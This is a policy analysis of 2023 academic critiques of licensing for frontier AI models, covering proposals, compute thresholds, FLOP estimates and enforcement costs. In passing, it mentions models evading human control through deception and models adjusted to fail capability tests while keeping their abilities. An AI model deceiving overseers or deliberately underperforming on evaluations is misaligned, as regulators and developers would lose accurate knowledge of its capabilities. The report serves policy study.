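# Academic critiques in 2023 of licensing for foundation models: was it unworkable?

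## The 2023 licensing proposals and their academic critics

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data and that people can then adapt to many uses. The best-known example in 2023 was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March and which could draft a speech, summarise a legal file or write computer code. A foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time is called a frontier model. Building one takes a great deal of training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that computers perform while the model learns. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, according to *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper from Microsoft, which built the machine. Running the finished model for customers also takes large data centres, though less specialised ones.

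Between May and September 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft, a group of AI policy researchers and two US senators each proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to obtain a government licence. Critics at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere replied that licensing would be nearly impossible to enforce, that nobody had clear criteria for who needs a licence or who deserves one, and that it would address the wrong harms.

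### What a licence is

A licence is government permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives vaccines as one example. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extensive information about the product, the manufacturer, the laboratory and clinical studies, and the draft label. The agency's reviewers then assess the application and sometimes inspect the manufacturer. Selling the vaccine before the FDA approves it is illegal, even if the vaccine is good.

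Other regulatory tools are less demanding than licensing. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the same Stanford-led team, considers licensing alongside disclosure, registration and audits. Disclosure requires a company to tell the public about a system, for instance how well it performs or what data went into it. Registration requires the company to tell the government about the system, sometimes with penalties for using an unregistered model. In an audit, someone checks before or after release that the system complies with a rule or standard. If vaccines fell only under these rules, a manufacturer would publish its trial results, register itself and its product with the FDA, and let an inspector in. Once the paperwork was in order, it could start selling without an official having to weigh the evidence and approve the sale.

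Statutes use these labels more loosely. American pesticide makers "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves one, so the registration works as a licence. Guha and colleagues point this out in the 2024 article, and add that many licensing schemes make registration or disclosure a condition of approval. Whether an AI law amounts to licensing therefore depends less on its name than on whether a developer has to wait for an official's consent.

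Licences also differ in how much the agency specifies in advance. The FDA publishes what a vaccine application must contain, while officials who license sensitive exports often decide case by case. An AI agency that decided case by case could begin work before anyone had agreed on a standard, but applicants would be unsure what would satisfy it.

Tom Wheeler calls a licence "an act of exclusion" in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a commentary for the Brookings Institution. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, overseeing more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He also describes how licences impose conditions. The English Parliament began to require licences for alehouses in 1552 to control the "abuses and disorders" in them, and publicans had to keep order to keep their licences. In much of the 2023 debate over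 AI, supporters of licensing focused on such conditions, while critics kept returning to the people licensing would shut out.

### Who proposed what

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as suggesting "licensing and testing requirements" that could apply to both the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities. Wheeler quotes him as also calling for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. It is unclear from the word "effort" whether a company would hold one licence for all its work or need a new one for each model. Senator Lindsey Graham told the same hearing that he favoured an agency that could issue and withdraw licences.

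Nine days later Microsoft endorsed Altman's call and added much of the detail. It proposed different rules for each layer of the AI industry. Applications, such as a bank's software for judging mortgage requests, would stay under existing law. Highly capable foundation models would need a licence for training and another permission for deployment, limited to permitted uses. The data centres that host these models would need their own licences. The conditions included security protections, compliance with export controls, and procedures to keep humans in control of autonomous systems that run critical infrastructure. A new government agency would administer the regime. Microsoft wanted it to cover only a small number of very advanced models, and said that defining which models those were would be one of the initial challenges.

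In July, Markus Anderljung and many co-authors published "Frontier AI Regulation", the fullest scholarly case for licensing that year. "Frontier AI Regulation" dealt with highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. According to Guha and colleagues' 2024 article, Anderljung and his co-authors compared such models to pharmaceutical drugs. Their main suggestion was that, where the risk passes a high threshold of severity, a developer should have to show that a model meets safety standards to obtain a licence before deploying it widely. They added that a licence for development might also be necessary, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release, and even a small trial deployment could make a dangerous model available. A company might also never release its model, but use it in-house to create other products to sell.

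In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which proposed an independent oversight body to license companies. According to the 2024 article, a company would have to register a "sophisticated general-purpose" model, or a model for use in high-risk situations, when it developed the model, and would need a licence to deploy it. To get the licence, the company would supply information about the model, maintain programmes for risk management, data governance, pre-deployment testing and the reporting of harmful incidents, and submit to audits by the oversight body. The scheme is broader than Microsoft's because it could cover even a modest model if it was for use in high-risk situations.

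A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in July went furthest towards licensing firms themselves. Their proposed commission would require "dominant" technology platforms, including those that offer generative AI, to hold a licence to operate, and it would measure dominance by monthly users and annual sales. Executives would have to certify every year that the company complied with a long list of duties, most of them about competition, privacy and consumer protection. This is an old kind of licensing, more like a bank charter than a vaccine approval, and academic critics focused mostly on the other proposals.

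Licensing release and licensing training have different weaknesses. A licence for release gives the agency a finished model to examine, but it comes too late to prevent a theft from the laboratory and does not cover a model that its owner keeps in-house. A licence for training comes early enough to address both problems, but there is not yet a model to examine. Microsoft conceded that larger models had shown abilities that nobody predicted and that could not be observed at smaller scale, and that developers had sometimes found a model's limits only through controlled releases to users. An agency that licenses training would therefore mostly have to judge the applicant. The conditions that Anderljung and his co-authors suggested for a development licence fit this: protection against theft, a risk assessment before each training run, and sound risk management, such as a register of incidents.

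### The Princeton essay and the Stanford study

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, responded to the first proposals in mid-2023 with a short essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They treat licensing as a form of non-proliferation, the policy of limiting a capability to a few approved actors, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. They argue that a licensing rule would restrain only developers who obeyed it, so the government would have to monitor data centres. As training became cheaper, it would have to monitor more of them and would need more help from other countries, all to gain at most "a few years of time". Licensing would also leave the best models in the hands of a few companies, which Kapoor and Narayanan expect to worsen several AI risks, including security flaws shared by thousands of applications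 that run on the same model. They would prefer to have a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profit organisations build and evaluate advanced models.

OpenAI and others had proposed licensing only the most powerful models, defined by a threshold of training compute. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their essay that this is "perhaps" more feasible, but they still think enforcement would require extraordinary government powers unless every capable actor complied voluntarily. Their argument is strongest against a permanent ban on unlicensed models with a given capability. It is weaker against a rule whose threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so that older capabilities no longer require a licence. The 2023 proposals seldom made clear which of the two they called for.

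Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence led a team of eleven that wrote the other main critique, which is longer and focuses more on institutions. Most of the team were lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists at Stanford; the others included Inioluwa Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their title plays on the "alignment problem", the worry that an AI system may pursue goals that differ from those of its makers. They argue that regulation can be misaligned too. They call it regulatory mismatch, or vertical misalignment, when a rule fails to reduce the harm it was meant to address, and value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, when it serves one public aim but undermines another. They also assess whether each proposal is technically feasible, meaning that experts agree on a technical way to carry it out,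 and institutionally feasible, meaning that the government has the capacity to run and enforce it. They do not consider whether Congress would pass it.

This study exists in three versions. Guha and colleagues first circulated it as an undated preprint, which was online by November 2023, when they linked to it from the policy brief. The George Washington Law Review published the final article in December 2024. The article keeps the central thesis and the four proposals under review but adds evidence from after 2023, such as a count of the AI medical devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024.

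The claims also vary in strength. In the 2023 brief, Guha and colleagues wrote that a licensing regime needs a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, and that these would take "months, if not years" to establish. That describes a delay rather than an impossibility, although they also warned in the same passage that licensing may prove infeasible. In the 2024 article they went further, writing that technical and institutional difficulties may make it "nearly impossible" for licensing to reduce the risks from foundation models.

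Neither version is a case against regulating AI. The team also examined disclosure, registration and audits, and found that many of the objections to licensing apply to them too. In the brief, they recommended that the government collect reports of harmful incidents alongside light registration of models, oversee private auditors, and strengthen existing agencies before considering a new one. Cuéllar had called for a national registry of large AI models in July 2023, with Gillian Hadfield and Tim O'Reilly. Critics of licensing disagree about whether to create a new agency. Wheeler wants one with the power to enforce standards on everyone who offers AI, and calls Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because it included both the agency and the standards.

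### Separate charges, and the work of an authority

The critics made three kinds of claim, often within a few lines of each other. The first is that licensing cannot be carried out, because unlicensed developers would escape notice or because no agreed tests exist. The second is that it targets the wrong harm. Guha and colleagues suggest in the brief that tighter rules for biological laboratories may do more against bioweapons than rules for AI models. The third is that its sponsors were insincere and wanted protection from competitors. Fortune (2025) lent some support to this suspicion when it described Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025, in which he called for regulation that "does not slow us down", as "worlds away" from his appearance in 2023. These claims need different evidence, because a company's motives do not determine whether its proposal can be enforced, and even perfect enforcement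 would not help if the danger lay elsewhere.

Whether licensing is workable depends on what the licensing authority would have to do. It would have to decide who needs a licence, based on training compute, capability or use, and catch developers who go ahead without one, including those abroad. It would have to test models or check others' tests, and decide when an updated model counts as a new one. It would also have to grant and refuse licences, and withdraw them from companies whose customers may already depend on the model.

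## Deciding which models need a licence

A licensing law needs a criterion that can be applied to planned models as well as finished ones, because a developer has to know before it starts training whether it needs a licence. If the answer depended on what the finished model could do, the developer might not learn that it had broken the law until it had trained the model.

The 2023 proposals mostly left open which models would need a licence. Altman spoke of a scale of capabilities, and Blumenthal and Hawley referred to sophisticated general-purpose models. Guha and colleagues collected further suggestions from the debate. Some people wanted to cover any model more advanced than GPT-4, while others preferred a minimum number of parameters (the numerical values a model adjusts as it learns) or a minimum amount of training compute. One draft bill would have used a score of at least 1300 on the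 SAT, the American college entrance test, as a criterion. Guha and colleagues doubted that such criteria would track the risks that had prompted the proposals.

### Dangerous capabilities

The most direct criterion would be whether a model is dangerous. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, wanted to regulate models that could have dangerous capabilities. Their examples were helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They thought no model in use in July 2023 had such capabilities but the next generation might, and they wanted some of the rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model had them.

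Guha and colleagues answer that machine learning researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk, so a regulator has no objective standard to apply. They had already warned in their 2023 brief that defining "dangerous capabilities" in a workable way involves value judgements and may not be technically possible. If a model helped an amateur plan a chemical attack, for example, an official would have to decide how much help is too much, whether to compare it with a search engine or a good textbook, and how much chemistry to assume the amateur already knows. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung sketch what a precise rule might look like: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y blank, so someone would still have to choose the values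 and then estimate the likelihood with and without the model.

Capabilities can also change after release, because users can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), find better ways to prompt it, or connect it to other software. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator could judge a model to be below the threshold and later learn that a prompting technique lifts it above. Scores on standard tests are also unreliable. A model may do well because the questions were in its training data, and a developer who wanted to escape the law could adjust a model to fail the test but keep its abilities.

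Criteria based on use would instead require a way to tell AI from other software. A law that covered AI in hospitals, for example, would have to separate it from the decision-support software that doctors have used for years, and nobody has defined the difference well.

The remaining option is to use the size of the model or of its training run, which officials can measure. Guha and colleagues call both loose proxies for capability. They argue that better methods let small models do what only large ones could do before, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. They cite Alpaca, a small Stanford model from March 2023, but it is fairly weak evidence. Alpaca followed instructions much as an OpenAI model of the time did, but that is far from matching GPT-4. Better evidence came at the end of 2024, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

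They make most of these points about registration, but argue that the problems are worse under licensing. Licensing proposals cover fewer models and impose heavier burdens on them, so they have to distinguish more accurately between models that need a licence and models that don't. Registering a harmless model takes a company an afternoon of paperwork, but if the model needs a licence, the company may have to wait months to sell it.

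### Bommasani's tiers and Wheeler's objection

Rishi Bommasani, one of the Stanford team, wrote a separate essay, *Drawing Lines* (2023), for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models as the European Union was finishing its AI Act. He considered four ways to decide which models deserve more scrutiny: the developer's characteristics, the resources used to build the model, its results on evaluations, and its impact on society.

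He rejected outright the use of a developer's characteristics to decide which models need a licence. Young companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had built some of the most influential models, so a measure like the number of employees would have missed them and included big firms that used foundation models for some minor purpose. He found evaluations "promising but immature", and he had helped design a well-known set of them.

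His view of compute was more mixed. People know how to measure it, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But research had shown only that more compute makes a language model better at predicting text. Nobody had shown that compute predicts a model's results on tests of risk, let alone its effects once people use it. Image generators need far less compute than leading text models, and some were already producing abusive pornography. A compute threshold low enough to include them would also cover many harmless text models. He concluded that compute was unsound as the only long-term basis for extra scrutiny.

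Bommasani preferred to sort models by their demonstrated impact. He drew on the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A foundation model's users are harder to count because people mostly reach it through other companies' products. He therefore suggested that every provider of a high-risk AI system should declare in a public database which foundation model it relied on. The next month the same centre, Stanford CRFM (2023), turned this into a proposal for the AI Act. Disclosure rules would apply to all foundation models, with outside audits and other duties added for those with a large impact. The EU's new AI Office would set the threshold and could change it quickly.

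Impact is a reasonable basis for supervising a product already on sale, but it is nearly useless for a licence that a developer must obtain before release, when the model has no users. Bommasani saw this difficulty and wrote that relying on impact alone makes it harder to intervene while a model is still in development. A licensing regime would therefore have to use compute, which he distrusted, instead of impact, which he thought was the fairest criterion. This problem weakens the case for licensing more than any particular fault in how compute is measured.

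Tom Wheeler also objected, in a Brookings commentary, that licensing only efforts above a certain scale would not cover what he calls "Small AI". These are the many open models that are cheaper and less powerful than "Big AI", the proprietary models of a few large companies, but "good enough" for most purposes. The Federal Communications Commission can license radio frequencies because they are scarce, but anyone can download an open model for free and modify it. Wheeler compares the result to pirate radio and recalls a station his agency shut down, which consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

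The comparison is slightly off, because a pirate broadcaster breaks the law, whereas someone who runs a model below the threshold does not need a licence. His complaint is really that the law would cover too little. How serious that is depends on the harm. Fraudsters and careless employers can do damage with a small model, so a compute threshold makes little sense for fraud and discrimination. The worry in the 2023 licensing papers was about abilities expected to appear first in the largest models, and for those a compute threshold is at least a plausible place to begin.

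### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds conceded much of this from the start. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ FLOP as an example in an appendix, wrote that they had no "definite recommendation", and found none of the definitions they considered fully satisfying. They were more hesitant than Bommasani implied when he wrote that they "suggest" this threshold. They liked it because it was simple and because anyone who can pay for that much compute can probably also pay to comply. At 2023 prices, a training run of that size would have cost around $100 million or more in compute alone.

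They also suggested lowering the threshold by formula as new models do better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Alternatively, the law could cover only models likely to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe, which would narrow its scope as regulators learned more. But a model smaller than a safe one may still be more dangerous because of better data or a new algorithm. One company could also publish the weights of a model just below the threshold and another could train it past the threshold, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested light duties for open models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

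Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, developed these remarks into a full defence. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would therefore use it only as an initial filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and which models need testing. The test results would then determine what precautions a developer must take. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, takes the same approach. Officials would monitor and test every model above the threshold and restrict only those whose results gave them a reason to.

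A filter that catches some harmless models does little damage, since testing will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody will test it. Defending compute thresholds as a first filter therefore works better against the complaint that they are too broad than against the complaint that small models catch up. The defence also relies on the second-stage tests, which Bommasani thought were not ready in 2023.

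Cohere, which develops language models itself, warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* that developers will game the threshold. Guha and colleagues had in mind the precedent of Nvidia, which designed slower chips that fell just under the limit when the United States banned exports of its fastest chips to China. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. They treat gains in algorithmic efficiency as gradual progress in the field, not as evasion. That distinction matters less to the regulator than they suggest, because the law doesn't cover an efficient model below the threshold, whatever its developer intended.

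### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate needs only two numbers. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then training compute C is roughly

C = 6 × N × D.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that the computer does for each token in training. It does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The result is the total number of operations for the whole training run, not the number per second, which measures a chip's speed. People abbreviate both as "FLOPS".

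A "mixture of experts" model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, because it sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. For such models, N is the number of active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, notes in its own estimates.

The EU's guidelines give two examples, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. "Model A", with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which matches the formula. "Model H" has only 1 billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 hours of chip time. The smaller model used almost nine times as much compute, so the number of parameters would be a poor guide by itself.

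Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. All 405 billion of its parameters are active, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta gives the same figure for its training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) rounds the data to 15 trillion tokens, which would lower the estimate to 3.6 × 10²⁵ but would not change the model's legal position.

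DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months later. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
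| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

DeepSeek's technical report put DeepSeek-V3 about level with Llama 3.1 405B on broad tests of knowledge and well ahead on mathematics and programming. These are the company's own results, but both models have open weights, so outsiders could repeat the tests. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore separates two models of similar ability, since Llama's training used almost four times that much compute and DeepSeek-V3's used a third of it. Guha and colleagues had predicted this failure, and it occurred within months of the AI Act's entry into force.

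The definition of N, the parameter count, matters as much as the threshold. If a statute used the total count, which is 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, the estimate would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. The active count is the right one because idle parameters add no arithmetic, but a legislature has to specify that count or define compute as the operations the computers actually performed.

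Smaller errors in measuring training compute matter much less. Heim and Koessler admit that no standard method exists, but compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes when frontier models cross a threshold by only about six months. Stanford CRFM, which was not enthusiastic about compute thresholds, called the cost of reporting compute "minimal", since developers probably track it anyway for business reasons.

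### The thresholds that legislators chose

President Biden signed the first major rule to use such a threshold in October 2023. His executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including models they were still planning. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³, which partly answers Bommasani's point that one number cannot suit every kind of model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) reported that no known model had yet crossed 10²⁶, so the general threshold probably applied only to planned models while the order was in force.

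The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting it to, and must supply its compute estimate and the method behind it. The provider may contest the label. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold, and may consider factors such as the number of business customers and other users. It could therefore apply the label to a model like DeepSeek-V3, and this power brings a little of Bommasani's impact test into the law.

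A much lower figure helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as an indication for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The FAQ adds that this is not an absolute rule, and a model above 10²³ FLOP that performs only a narrow task can fall outside the definition.

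American states returned to the 10²⁶ threshold and added a test of company size. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also combine compute with revenue. Revenue is a characteristic of the developer, the basis that Bommasani had rejected. His reason is weaker now that the start-ups he named have become very large businesses, but it would still apply to a well-funded new laboratory with no product to sell yet.

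None of these laws requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model simply because it is above the threshold. Being above it mostly means having to notify, test, document and report. A year after SB 53 passed, California still had to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

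### Compute after the main training run

The classic formula describes pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model and train it further on selected tasks. The EU counts the compute used in all these stages towards its threshold, along with compute used to produce artificial training data. SB 53 also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

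Heim and Koessler advised against counting fine-tuning compute toward the threshold in 2024. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to keep remeasuring it. They also thought the amounts were too small to matter, since fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest case they cited among comparable models took about 14%. Yet they acknowledged that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A developer could therefore make a model far more capable while barely changing the compute total that the law depends on.

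Their argument about small amounts looks weaker now, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it solved them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had apparently started from a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Counting the later stages would not have helped, since Epoch's estimate already included them.

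These thresholds all exclude the compute a model uses while answering. A model's performance can improve without further training if the developer lets it work on each problem for longer.

### Crude or unusable

Whether criteria this rough are usable depends partly on how many models they cover. Guha and colleagues feared that paperwork would overwhelm a registry, and noted that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already held more than 120,000. Compute thresholds cover far fewer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Epoch data showing 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. For 10²⁶, its median forecast is 7 models by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 (with a range of 12 to 38) and 81 by the end of 2028. If the median forecasts are right, a regulator using the higher threshold would have about 17 new models to assess in 2026 and about 34 in 2028.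 By comparison, the Food and Drug Administration approved 221 medical devices that use AI in 2023, although a single frontier model is much harder to assess than most of those.

Frontier systems also come from few companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten in the United States. The few companies able to train at the frontier did so only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours authorising only developers who accept oversight. According to the same paper, 10²⁶ operations had by then become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

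The growth rates in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply that about 77 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, and 165 by the end of 2028. Most of the later ones will be well behind the frontier at the time, so the EU will have to raise the threshold or spend its time on models that nobody finds alarming. Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler recognise these opposing pressures and do not claim to know which should prevail.

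Lowering the compute threshold would also bring in small models. A legislature might choose 10²⁴ FLOP to cover DeepSeek-V3 with some room to spare. But by the estimate in *UberWeb*, that threshold would also cover Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model small enough to run on a good laptop, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. No single compute threshold would exclude models like that and still leave a margin for the next improvement in efficiency. The legislature would need a second criterion, such as test results or the number of users, and each brings back the difficulties that compute avoids.

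The critics were right that compute does not measure danger, and the cases of 2024 and 2025 support this better than their own examples did. But several legislatures have written criteria that companies and officials can apply, so the critics were wrong if they meant that this was impossible. These criteria rely mainly on compute, which developers can easily estimate in advance.

A threshold that works for notification may not work for licensing. GPT-5 might fall below it, but OpenAI would still be on the regulator's list because of its other models, and officials could ask about the new one. An efficient newcomer like DeepSeek might not be on the list. If developers only have to notify the regulator, officials can correct that omission by writing to the company. Under a licensing law, the newcomer could release its model immediately, while a competitor with a similar but less efficient model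 would have to wait for permission.

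## Catching developers who train without a licence

A licensing authority has to regulate the developers who apply and also find those who train without a licence, including any who want a model for the purposes the law exists to prevent. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would fail to catch unlicensed developers. Their argument depends on how fast training gets cheaper, so it can be checked against later evidence.

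### The enforcement argument

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that the government would have to watch data centres, because malicious developers would ignore the law. Operators would report any customer who used more than a set amount of computing, and officials could investigate. This works only while a dangerous model takes an unusual amount of computing. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability for less money and with a smaller run. The government then has to lower the reporting threshold, so operators report more innocent customers. Eventually so many people can afford the run that nobody can police them all, and licensing will have delayed malicious developers by a few years at most.

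The conclusion follows if the state cannot detect small training runs, the cost of a given capability falls quickly, and the government wants to keep that capability from everyone without a licence.

To support the claim about falling costs, Kapoor and Narayanan say that training an image classifier of the same quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. This understates their case, because the figure counts only the savings from better methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the underlying result as a 97.7% cut in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012, which is the same 44-fold fall. The computing power that a dollar buys was also doubling about every two years, so it grew about 11-fold over the seven years. The cost in dollars may therefore have fallen around 500-fold.

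### What Falcon cost

Their other example is Falcon, one of the most capable open language models in mid-2023. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that a developer could train such a model for less than $1 million. According to their footnote, training took 60 days on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, and renting one A100 from Amazon cost between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour.

384 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 chip-hours

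The training run would cost about $0.8 million at the lowest hourly price and about $2.3 million at the highest. The estimate holds only if the developer pays less than about $1.81 an hour. Kapoor and Narayanan note that bulk customers usually get a discount, so the low price is reasonable, but the sum covers one successful run and leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

This hardly affects the argument, since a criminal group that could raise one million dollars could probably raise two. A bigger problem is that Falcon took much less computation than the models people wanted to license. An A100 performs at most about 312 trillion operations a second, so the whole run took at most about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 16 times as much, and Pilz and colleagues cite a report that it cost up to $100 million. Falcon is good evidence that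 many organisations could build a decent language model in 2023, but weak evidence of how soon they could build one comparable to GPT-4.

### How long a licence would hold

A simple formula helps here. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a very large training run, and that the authorities can reliably detect runs down to one hundredth of that size. Call this ratio R, so R = 100. If better methods cut the compute needed for the capability by a factor of g every year, then a run that produces it becomes too small to detect after

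t = ln(R) / ln(g)

years. A 100-fold fall is a natural case to try, because it would bring GPT-4's reported $100 million down to roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan thought Falcon cost. In their image-recognition example the compute fell 44-fold in seven years, so g is about 1.7 and t is about 8.5 years. By that measure a licence would last much longer than they claimed.

Better surveillance adds time only slowly, because t depends on the logarithm of R. If compute needs fall threefold a year, a government that learns to detect runs ten times smaller gains about two years. If they fall tenfold a year, it gains one. To contain the same capability for five more years, it would have to detect runs 243 times smaller in the first case and 100,000 times smaller in the second. Kapoor and Narayanan warned about such "increasingly draconian" surveillance.

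The formula assumes that the rate of improvement is constant and that the unlicensed developer is as skilled as the leading companies and knows all their methods. A less skilled developer would take longer. The formula also assumes that nobody steals the original model or publishes its weights, since either would end the delay immediately.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Estimates of g range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is about 10 times a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

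The estimates are uncertain because researchers have little data. One method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Often only a few models qualify. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports estimates by this method that range from a 2-fold to a 400-fold fall in the compute needed each year, with a median of about 10-fold, and calls the method quite unreliable. The alternative is to fit a statistical model of how ability depends on compute and time. Ho did this in an earlier paper, where he assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given moment. He now accepts that this is false, and reports a critic's calculation that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

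*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates, which appear to agree more closely: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a guess of a fourfold improvement a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and a figure of threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last can't confirm an estimate of how fast training improves, because it concerns the cost of running a model. It is based on what customers pay to use open-weight models, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed.

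*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggests a much faster rate, with the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falling by a factor of about 60 each year. It tracks the smallest amount of compute that any model has needed to reach that level. This is close to what a licensing authority would want to know, since it measures how little compute someone needs to match an existing achievement. The figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability, so it is at best a rough indication.

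Developers can catch up cheaply partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case, because an unlicensed developer could buy access to a licensed model and train on its output, unless the seller noticed and cut the developer off.

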